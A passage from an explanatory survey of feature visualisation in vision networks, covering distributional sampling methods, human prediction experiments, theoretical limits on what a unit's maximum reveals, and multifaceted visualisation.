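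Comparing trained networks offers some reassurance that the pictures don't depend only on the constraint. In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) used one technique to picture randomly chosen units in five vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. The pictures differed in the later layers, where CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, seemed to have units for recognizable things, while three of the others seemed more sensitive to textures. The constraint was the same for all five, so it can't explain these differences. In the early layers, all five mostly produced simple low-level patterns. The networks may have learned similar things there, or the shared architecture and technique may produce such patterns even without training. Pictures from an untrained network with the same architecture would help distinguish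 these explanations.

### Drawing typical images instead of the best one

Even with constraints, feature visualisations usually activate units much more than natural images do, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, observe. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that looking for a single best image is the wrong goal. They want a varied set of images that are still natural but activate the unit more than usual. If *p*(*x*) is how common an image is among natural images and *s*(*x*) is its activation, the set should follow the distribution

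*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · e^(β*s*(*x*)) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β sets how strongly the activation counts. They derive this formula from two requirements. The average activation must reach a chosen target, and *q* must otherwise stay as close to *p* as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) over images drawn from *q*, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

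Suppose a unit's activation is always 0, 1 or 2. The table compares keeping only the images with an activation of at least 1 to reweighting all of them, with β chosen so that each extra point of activation makes an image ten times as likely as before:

| Activation | Natural images | Images above the cutoff | Reweighted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 32% |
| 1 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 36% |

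Nine in ten of the images above the cutoff only just reach it, which is one of Zhou and colleagues' objections to cutoffs. Another is that a small change in the cutoff can abruptly replace many of the images. Reweighting changes the mixture gradually, but about a third of the reweighted images in this example don't activate the unit at all, which could mislead someone looking at them. A larger β would reduce that share, so the analyst still has to choose a value for β.

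They object to retrieving the top few images from a data set for a different reason. The collection is finite, and the top few images may show only one of the things that activate a unit. In one case, the images that activated a unit most showed a tennis ball, while those that activated it moderately mostly showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court. A person who saw only the top images would probably not expect the unit to respond to an empty court.

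Another problem with single maxima is that the most likely outcome can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 40 tails. Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for 100 independent numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The most likely draw is all zeros, but fewer than one draw in a million comes within half the typical distance of it. They also show that maximising *s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) is equivalent to finding the most likely image under a distribution that uses the penalty in place of *p*. Using a roughness penalty therefore amounts to assuming that smoothness is all that makes an image natural.

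Nguyen and colleagues' survey already describes activation maximisation as sampling from a model that combines an image distribution with the network under study. The method draws these samples by adding random noise to each update.

### Results on DINOv3

Nobody knows the distribution of natural images exactly, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little of the noise at a time. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image, calculates how to change the current image so that the finished one activates the unit more, and adds that change. This only approximates the formula. An exact method would need a correction for each level of noise, trained separately for every unit.

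EnergyDPS was tested on DINOv3, a recent image model, by picturing features instead of single units. These features are entries in a dictionary learned by a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries. For 100 features, EnergyDPS and its rivals were adjusted to reach about the same activation, and two programs then rated the quality of the pictures. One rival, DiffExplainer, searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that activate the feature.

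| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct optimization, labelled MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |

EnergyDPS scored best on both measures, though only barely on NRQM. The comparison with MACO is doubtful, because the paper's appendix describes that baseline as adjusting pixels directly, unlike Fel and colleagues' method. The measures also favor EnergyDPS because they rate how good an image looks, and a diffusion model trained on photographs should do well at that whether or not its pictures represent the feature.

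Four people and two AI models also rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept. The people's ratings averaged 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for the baseline labelled MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. One person rated EnergyDPS only slightly above that baseline (2.90 against 2.77), while another rated it far higher (3.57 against 1.02). None of the raters had to predict which new images would activate a feature.

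EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per picture, and direct optimization took 48. Zhou and colleagues report 4,252 seconds for searching the data set, but this overstates the time needed to find natural exemplars, because one pass through the images can record the activations of every feature.

With this method, too, it is hard to separate what the unit responds to from what the constraint adds. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, the average QualiCLIP score fell from 0.579 to 0.479. They acknowledge that a narrow model can distort the pictures. Even their usual model may miss things that activate a feature but don't occur in natural images.

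Another of their experiments shows how much a constraint can change the picture. They took one feature and added a second goal to the search, matching a caption that described a great white shark. As they strengthened this goal, the content of the pictures changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. When they made the second goal matching a particular photograph instead, the pictures came to resemble it, again at about the same activation. Very different images can therefore activate a feature about equally strongly, and the constraint helps determine which of them a person sees.

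## Do feature visualisations help people predict what a unit does?

To apply forward simulation to a unit, researchers show people images that activate it and ask them to predict how it will respond to new ones. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) believed they were the first to run this test on units inside a network rather than on its final output (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*).

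In each trial, a participant saw two sets of reference images at the sides of the screen, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each extreme of the unit's responses, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either synthetic, made by Olah and colleagues' method, or natural exemplars. The network was Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier from the mid-2010s on which Olah and colleagues had developed their method.

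In the first experiment, ten people with experience of such networks judged 45 units. They were right in 82% of trials with the synthetic images and 92% with the photographs. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 64% and 84% of trials, respectively. They were also more confident with the photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images they did little better than chance, so both kinds of image helped.

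The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and varied the number of reference images:

| Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 65% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

Experts and laypeople didn't differ significantly, though 23 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. In the first experiment, people did about as well on randomly chosen units as on nine the researchers had picked because their pictures looked easy to interpret. This is some evidence against the suspicion that published pictures come from unusually clear units.

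Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That seems right for most purposes, but it leaves open whether synthetic images would be more helpful for predicting responses to very unusual inputs.

### Which part of the photograph matters?

If the photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show dogs, the unit might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. A synthetic image should make clear which, because it is supposed to contain only what activates the unit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this by covering parts of photographs.

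The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of Inception V1 and covered part of it with a plain square, 90 pixels wide, trying different positions. They kept the copy in which the unit's activation was highest and the copy in which it was lowest. Participants saw the original and both copies, and had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who has worked out that the unit detects dogs' eyes should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible.

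The experiment involved 323 crowd workers. The main analysis used 50 in each of five groups, which differed only in their reference images. Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic images (67% for the crowd workers alone) and 60% with no reference images. Natural exemplars gave about the same result as synthetic images, and so did photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. Combining synthetic images and photographs did no better, although researchers commonly look at both together.

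Even the gain over having no images is smaller than it looks. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple rules that ignore the unit. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave the right answer 63% of the time, as did choosing the copy whose square hid the area with less contrast. People who had the images scored only four or five percentage points higher than these rules.

The two researchers who designed the task took it themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. But the task was hard, because a square of fixed size may hide only part of what the unit responds to, and in some trials the two copies had similar activations. People did better when the activations differed more. This difficulty may have lowered everyone's scores, but it doesn't explain why the synthetic images had no clear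 advantage over the photographs.

### Nine networks

Units in newer networks may be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so fewer of them may have to respond to several unrelated things, and networks trained on more data make mistakes more like people's. To test this, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the first task, with two different photographs, on nine networks. These had between 7 million and 89 million weights and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. They tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

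The researchers found that scale did not make networks easier to understand. With natural exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the networks was easier to understand than Inception V1. Synthetic images were less helpful than exemplars for all seven networks on which the researchers tried them. They left out the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for them. Synthetic images also tended to be less helpful for networks that classified images more accurately.

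Synthetic images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 network trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but exemplars were still far better. People also had trouble judging when to trust the synthetic images. Their confident answers were more often right than their less confident ones for almost every network when they saw exemplars, but for two networks at most when they saw synthetic images.

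### Slightly less extreme photographs

In all the tests with two different photographs, the researchers made the choice as easy as possible. In the main test on nine networks, the strongly activating photograph ranked between 181st and 200th for its unit among the roughly 1.28 million training images, just behind the reference photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the test on two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with captions, using strongly activating photographs from the 99th percentile. A photograph at that percentile ranks about 12,800th, so it still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. The weakly activating photographs were also less extreme than before, but the reference images stayed the same. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural exemplars and fell almost to chance with synthetic images.

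This result matters most because it comes closest to how someone would use the pictures. Out of 10,000 new photographs, only one or two would activate a unit as strongly as those in the main test, and about 100 would be above the 99th percentile. Nearly all the photographs a person might want to make predictions about would activate the unit less than that. The 82% accuracy in the first experiment therefore applies to very rare images, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for ordinary ones. Some units that people understood well from exemplars in the easy version also became much harder to predict when the photographs were less extreme.

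The harder test might be unfair, because a unit could respond to one thing at its very highest activations and to another a little lower down. The reference images would then show the wrong thing. The researchers respond that activations have a single peak and tail off smoothly, with no separate bump at the top. They show this for 15 units of Inception V1, which wasn't one of the two networks in the harder test. A smooth distribution also doesn't prove that the same thing activates the unit at every level. But if something else does activate it lower down, the pictures leave that out, which counts against them as a guide to the unit.

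A better reason for caution is that the harder test left out Inception V1 and the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the networks for which synthetic images had been most helpful. The images might have helped more if the test had included them. All three experiments also used Olah and colleagues' method, so they can't establish how well later methods work.

### Replacing the participants with a program

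Testing each of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception V1 this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) had a program take the test instead of people.

The program uses DreamSim, a network trained to judge the similarity of images as people do. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a new photograph *q* and a set of reference images *E*. For each photograph, the program calculates how much more it resembles the strongly activating references *E*⁺ than the weakly activating ones *E*⁻:

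Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻)

If *q*⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit strongly and *q*⁻ the other one, the estimated chance of a correct choice is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α[Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)]))

where the researchers set the constant α using a small share of the human results. Suppose *q*⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and *q*⁻ has a similarity of 0.4 to both. Then Δ is 0.3 for the first and 0 for the second, so *p* is above one half. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such pairs.

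These scores closely matched the human results from the nine networks, with a correlation of 0.98 for whole-network averages and 0.80 for individual units, which is about as high as the noise in the human data allows. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to pick the units it rated easiest and hardest in two networks, then tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest. The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. These main results used natural exemplars as references, so they aren't evidence about synthetic images.

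The program only compares how images look and does not work out what a unit detects. Since it reproduces people's scores so well, people may also do much of the task by matching appearances. Similarly, participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves predicted an AI's answers but could not name its rule. Matching produces correct predictions, but it may stop working when a new photograph looks less like the references, which could partly explain why accuracy fell so quickly in the harder test.

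### A shortcut in the task

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another way to score above chance without understanding the unit. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These contain little or no information about what the unit detects, so accuracy should have dropped to chance (50%). It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

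Participants could still use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the photographs. Three people in Borowski and colleagues' experiments said these images were important for their decisions. Knowing what a unit doesn't respond to is useful but limited, and it helps much less when neither photograph resembles the weakly activating images.

The shortcut makes comparisons between networks unreliable because it raised the score more for one network than for the other. In the nine-network experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own baseline and the transformer about 26 above its own, which reverses the order. The shortcut is less of a problem for comparing synthetic images with exemplars. Participants did better with a photograph than with a synthetic image even when they saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly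 activating ones.

### Newer networks and combinations of units

Another reply to the disappointing results is that they concern single units. If a network represents something with a combination of units, a picture of one unit may be hard to use, however good the method. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed each feature has its own unit. They argue that the assumption can't be entirely wrong because people did better than chance, but combinations might still be easier to understand.

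Colin and colleagues tested combinations of units, called features, that sparse autoencoders found in six vision transformers. Two of the transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned from labelled images, and the other four were more recent general-purpose models, including DINOv3. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture made with MACO, nine natural exemplars and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in the exemplars. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A click scored 50 if the place had average activation for that photograph and 100 if it was the most active place. In a separate task, people described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

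| Network | Median score for clicks | Average confidence in descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People scored well above 50 for every network, which is more encouraging than the earlier results. The features were also among the three most important for the network's classification of a randomly chosen image, so the researchers didn't pick them for being easy. But the clicks show only that people can find a feature in a photograph, which is easier than judging how strongly one photograph activates it compared with another. Participants also saw the synthetic picture, the exemplars and the heatmaps together, so the results don't show how much the synthetic picture contributed.

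The four general-purpose models all scored worse than ViT-B, which is the same size, and higher image-classification accuracy wasn't associated with better scores. This agrees with the earlier finding that progress in vision models doesn't automatically make their parts easier to understand. DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks, but people were most confident about it, so people's confidence is again a poor guide to whether they have understood a feature.

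The best predictor of a network's score was how concentrated its features' activations were within an image. The nine-network experiment had found no such relationship, but it compared individual units, whereas Colin and colleagues compared the averages of only six networks. Concentrated features may also be easier to point to, though Colin and colleagues tried to correct for that in their scoring.

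### Do better pictures help more?

Zimmermann and colleagues also concede that networks might already be understandable with a method nobody has found yet. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) offers one later candidate. To visualise a unit, it adjusts an image until the activations in several layers are distributed like those of real reference images, such as the photographs that activate the unit most, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For units inside the network, it weights those activations by how much they contribute to the unit, so that grass behind an animal, for example, influences the picture less.

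In VITAL's first study, 58 volunteers rated how well pictures of classes matched the class's name and how well pictures of inner units matched image patches that strongly activated those units. They also described pictures of classes in their own words. VITAL did better than its rivals on all three tasks. Only the descriptions come close to testing understanding, and they concern the network's final outputs. The ratings for inner units are biased towards VITAL because it searches for pictures that resemble such patches.

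The second study had 42 participants choose between images for four class outputs and nine inner units of a ResNet-50, following an earlier protocol:

| Method | Correct, class outputs | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Olah and colleagues' method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

VITAL's lead over MACO for inner units is small. It amounts to eight answers out of 126 if each person answered three questions per method, which is consistent with the percentages. The scores also can't be compared with those from earlier experiments. Olah and colleagues' method scored 87.3% here but only 68% in the experiment with covered photographs, so this test was probably much easier.

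Neither study compared VITAL with natural exemplars, which had matched or beaten synthetic images in every earlier comparison. This is a serious omission because VITAL builds its picture of an inner unit from natural exemplars, and people could look at those instead. VITAL's picture might still be more helpful if it leaves out incidental features that the exemplars share, such as the grass behind the animals. Görgün and colleagues could test this by showing people either VITAL's picture or the exemplars, then asking whether covering the animal or covering the grass in a new photograph lowers the unit's activation more.

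## What does a unit's maximum say about the rest of its behaviour?

With synthetic images as their guide, people did little better than guess once the new photographs were slightly less extreme. Better pictures might not solve this, because the highest point of a function reveals little about its other values. Consider two functions of a number *x* between 0 and 1:

*f*(*x*) = *x*

*g*(*x*) = *x*⁵⁰

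Both have their lowest value, 0, at *x* = 0 and their highest value, 1, at *x* = 1. But at *x* = 0.9, the first gives 0.9 and the second about 0.005. The first is above 0.5 for half of all inputs, and the second for only 1.4%.

If these were two units in a network, activation maximisation would find the same input for both, so their feature visualisations would be identical. But one unit would respond to anything that roughly resembled that input, and the other only to a near-perfect match.

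### Predicting a function from its extremes

In their theory of this problem, Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function *f* that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that a feature visualisation provides the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, along with those activations, *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ. This assumption is generous, since a real search can miss the true maximum.

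Geirhos and colleagues define understanding a unit as being able to predict its activation for a new input. A decoder is any rule, such as a program or a person's judgment, that uses the four things to make a prediction for every possible input. They consider three standards for a decoder. It might predict the activation exactly, predict it within a chosen margin, or only tell whether it is closer to *f*ₘₐₓ or to *f*ₘᵢₙ. If it can't do even the last, they argue, the visualisation hasn't provided any meaningful understanding.

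A very simple decoder predicts the value halfway between *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ for every input. The activation never leaves that range, so the prediction is never off by more than half the width of that range (their Proposition 1). The decoder uses only these two activations and ignores the pictures.

According to Theorem 1, the pictures don't allow any decoder to guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network. For every decoder and every unit, there is another unit with the same four things for which

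largest error ≥ (*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ) / 2

The proof uses a pair of functions. If the lowest activation is 0 at *x* = 0 and the highest is 1 at *x* = 1, they are

*f*₁(*x*) = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*f*₂(*x*) = min(1, 2*x*)

The function *f*₁ stays at 0 until *x* = 0.5 and then rises to 1, while *f*₂ reaches 1 by *x* = 0.5 and stays there. (Each function has a flat part, so one of its extremes occurs at many inputs, but tilting the flat parts slightly removes the ties and hardly changes the result.) A decoder receives the same four things for both functions, so it must make the same prediction for both. If it predicts 0.7 at *x* = 0.5, it is off by 0.7 for *f*₁ and by 0.3 for *f*₂. Its worst-case error is smallest if it predicts 0.5, which is off by 0.5 for each function. By Proposition 1, a decoder can already achieve that without the pictures.

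Theorem 2 uses the same pair of functions for the easiest standard. At *x* = 0.5, one function is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum, so whichever extreme the decoder gives is wrong for one of them.

The result also holds on average over all inputs. The two functions differ by a mean of 0.5, so any set of predictions has a mean error of at least 0.25 for one of them. A single unit can compute *f*₁, and two units can compute *f*₂ as max(0, 2*x*) − max(0, 2*x* − 1). Training can also produce either function. If training cases with input *x* are labelled "yes" with probability *f*₁(*x*), the network that best predicts those labels computes *f*₁, and using *f*₂(*x*) as the probability would lead to *f*₂.

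### How much we would have to know already

A decoder can do better if we know more about the unit in advance. Geirhos and colleagues worked through a series of assumptions, most of which turn out not to be enough:

| What we know about the unit | Can we predict its activation, even approximately? | Can we tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
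| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| Training has minimized the network's expected error | No | No |
| Its activation can't change faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs rise | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
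| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that there is no guarantee. A decoder may still be right about a particular unit.

The entry for weighted sums may be surprising, because the picture of the unit 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ revealed both weights when the search limited the length of the input. Pixel values are limited differently, since each can range separately from 0 to 1. Under that limit, this unit and the unit 6*x*₁ + *x*₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 7 at (1, 1). But for the input (1, 0), the first unit gives 3, which is closer to the minimum, and the second gives 6, which is closer to the maximum. The best input now shows only that both weights are positive. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a penalty to the search could make such units predictable again. That helps only with linear units, because a deep unit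 has no single set of weights to recover.

For convex units, they prove that no decoder can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range, but the true limit is higher. Both *x* and *x*⁵⁰ are convex, and any prediction of the output at *x* = 0.9 is off by at least 0.447 for one of them. With higher powers and inputs closer to 1, this error can get as close to half the range as we like.

A limit on how fast the activation can change is more promising. Suppose a function of one input goes from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. If it can never rise faster than *x*, it must equal *x*. If it can rise twice as fast, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are both possible, so the limit no longer determines the function. Activations in ordinary image networks can change very fast, as adversarial examples show. They tend to change more slowly in networks trained to resist such examples, which may be why synthetic images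 were more helpful for the one network of this kind in the nine-network experiment.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether people find more linear units easier to understand, using 84 units of Inception V1 for which Zimmermann and colleagues had human scores. They started searches from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next, which it never does in a linear unit. People did better on units whose gradient turned less over the first few steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But this relationship weakened over the full 512 steps, and a second measure, how far the search departed from a straight line, had no relationship with the scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, which seems right, since only one of the two measures suggests that people understand more linear units better.

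### Possible units and actual ones

The theorems concern the worst case. For any unit that a decoder predicts correctly, there could be another with the same picture that it gets wrong, but the theorems don't show how often trained networks contain such a unit. They are therefore consistent with people beating chance, as they did with highly activating photographs. The units in those experiments may have happened to behave as people assumed.

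Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions, which ordinary training could easily produce, and that a person looking at a picture can't know in advance which kind of unit it shows. They leave open how common misleading units are, because estimating that would require knowing much more about which functions training tends to produce. So the theory explains why a picture can't be enough by itself, but only experiments can show how much the pictures mislead people about actual networks.

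Geirhos and colleagues argue that their results also apply to natural exemplars, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently elsewhere. This is true of the most activating photographs, but an analyst can also use photographs from across a unit's whole range, which would show much of the behaviour that the maximum leaves out. Running a network on a photograph takes little compute, and a single measurement at *x* = 0.9 would distinguish *x* from *x*⁵⁰. Some of the reweighted images that Zhou and colleagues generate also have lower activations.

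### Following a picture through the network

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in an ordinary network, Inception V1. They reasoned that if a picture explains how the network processes photographs of cats, the picture and the photographs should activate similar units as they pass through the layers. They chose units in the last layer because each corresponds to one class, so there is no doubt about what it is supposed to detect. The test used ten randomly chosen classes and ten visualisations of each, made by Olah and colleagues' method.

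At each layer, they ranked all the activations for one image from lowest to highest, did the same for a second image, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. But even photographs of unrelated things have some similarity, so the raw number is hard to judge. They therefore rescaled it:

normalised similarity = (*s*ᵥ − *s*ₒ) / (*s*ₛ − *s*ₒ)

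Here *s*ᵥ is the average similarity between visualisations and photographs of the same class, *s*ₛ the similarity between photographs of the same class, and *s*ₒ the similarity between photographs of different classes. The normalised similarity is 1 if visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if they resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do. If *s*ᵥ, *s*ₛ and *s*ₒ were 0.34, 0.50 and 0.30, it would be (0.34 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.2.

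Through the first two thirds of the layers, the normalised similarity was roughly zero, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of airplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose in the last third. Some rise is to be expected there, because the search is designed to activate the class unit, and the layers just before that unit supply its inputs. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation could differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges, but argue that it should match photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

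Visualisations might do badly on this test because any unusual image would. To check, the researchers recalculated *s*ₛ and *s*ₒ with a collection of new photographs of the same classes and another of objects that belong to none of the network's classes. In both, photographs of the same kind of object were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. This rules out the explanation that the photographs only need to be unfamiliar, but both images in each pair came from the same new collection. A more direct control would compare an unusual image of a cat, such as a drawing, with ordinary photographs of cats.

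A low score is also limited evidence. The ranking weights every activation equally, and the largest layer has about 800,000. A picture could activate the few units that matter most for "cat" in the same way as a photograph and still score low because it differs almost everywhere else. The formula also divides by a very small number in layers where photographs of the same class are hardly more similar than photographs of different classes, which magnifies noise. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where this difference in similarity was below 0.01 and smoothed the results over neighboring layers.

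They describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a visualisation to be trustworthy. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass easily but would mislead people about what the unit detects. Passing is less clearly necessary if the aim is to help people predict the unit's activation. A cartoon of a cat might show a person exactly what a unit detects even if the network processes cartoons and photographs differently.

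### Other networks

The test covered one network, one method and the last layer, so it can't show whether inner units or newer methods have the same problem. Görgün and colleagues provide related evidence from five other networks, although they didn't repeat the test. They made pictures of classes and gave them back to the same network to classify. The table shows how often the network named the class that the picture was supposed to represent:

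| Network | Olah and colleagues' method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 29% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60% | 66% | 99.97% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16% | 9% | 99.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25% | 44% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17% | 25% | 90% |

Four of the five networks misclassified most of the pictures made with the first two methods, even though the search was meant to raise the right class's score. Another class's score can rise even more, as with the hartebeest and the impala. Görgün and colleagues also mapped the activations in the second-to-last layer for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five separate clusters, but the pictures made with Olah and colleagues' method were all close together and far from any of the photographs.

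VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the right clusters, partly because VITAL matches its pictures' activations to those of real photographs. It would probably do well on Geirhos and colleagues' test for the same reason. Doing well would show that its pictures produce activations similar to those of photographs, but not that people who see the pictures can predict what a unit will do.

### Four times as strong as a face

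A feature visualisation can also show correctly what something responds to but give a very wrong idea of how strongly it responds. Neuroscientists already know roughly what some brain areas respond to, so we can check visualisations of those areas against that knowledge. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied feature visualisation to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain activity from the activations of a video network. For each of seven brain areas, they searched for still images that raised the predicted activity there above the average elsewhere.

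One of these was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. Its predicted activity, on a scale where zero is the average, was as follows:

| Image | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The optimized images for this area contained eyes, noses and mouths, so a person who saw them would probably guess that the area responds to faces. The best one produced about four times as much predicted activity as the photograph. On a scale from noise to the optimized image, the photograph is only 28% of the way up, so in this respect the face area is more like *x*⁵⁰ than *x*. Someone who knew only the two ends of that scale might well expect a clear photograph of a face to be near the top.

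The pictures for some other areas wouldn't even suggest the right category. The parahippocampal place area responds to scenes and buildings, but its pictures showed mostly parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to interpret further. The pictures for MT, an area that responds to motion, showed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. A person who knew nothing else about MT might conclude that it detects streaks. The search covered only still images, so it could not have found a moving one, even if MT responds most to one.

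Bladon and Bent ran each search five times and found that the image with the highest predicted activity wasn't always the most face-like. They recommend choosing representative images by eye rather than by predicted activity. This gives clearer illustrations but weaker evidence, because a researcher who expects a face and picks the most face-like of several images is likely to find one.

The factor of four is only a rough guide, because it rests on one photograph and one drawing. All the numbers are predictions by TRIBE v2, and nobody showed the images to people in a brain scanner. The real face area might respond much less to the optimized image, because the high predicted response could come from a quirk of the model.

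### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods, including photographs from a data set. In a poster on the same work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues describe generating hypotheses as one of the best uses of the method. They also found that somebody with access to a network can alter it to change its visualisations with little effect on its behaviour, so they advise outside auditors not to rely on the pictures.

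Suppose a unit's picture seems to show dogs' ears. An analyst could guess that the unit responds to dogs' ears, then test this by measuring its activation for dogs with their ears covered, for cats' ears, and for small or blurred ears. Strong activations for dogs without visible ears would count against the guess. The small and blurred ears would show how quickly the activation falls as the image becomes less like the picture, which is how *x* and *x*⁵⁰ differ.

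## Is a single unit the right thing to picture?

A unit may respond to several forms of one thing, such as red and green peppers, or to unrelated things, so a single image may not represent everything it responds to.

### Storefronts and rows of apples

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call a unit multifaceted if it responds to several forms of one thing. Their main example is the "grocery store" output of CaffeNet, which has to respond to rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a storefront seen from the parking lot. A search that starts from random noise may produce an image with apples in one corner and part of a storefront in another, because nothing restricts the search to one form.

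Their remedy is to start a separate search for each form:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and record the 4,096 activations that each one produces in a late layer.
2. Compress each list of activations to two numbers, so that images the network treats alike lie close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the center of each cluster, which gives a blurry picture.
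5. Run activation maximisation from each blurry picture instead of from noise.

This works because the search climbs to a peak near its starting point. The pictures for "bell pepper" showed peppers of different colors, alone or in groups, and those for "movie theater" showed the rows of seats and the building from outside. For each unit inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. They found several facets at every level of the network, and more in later layers.

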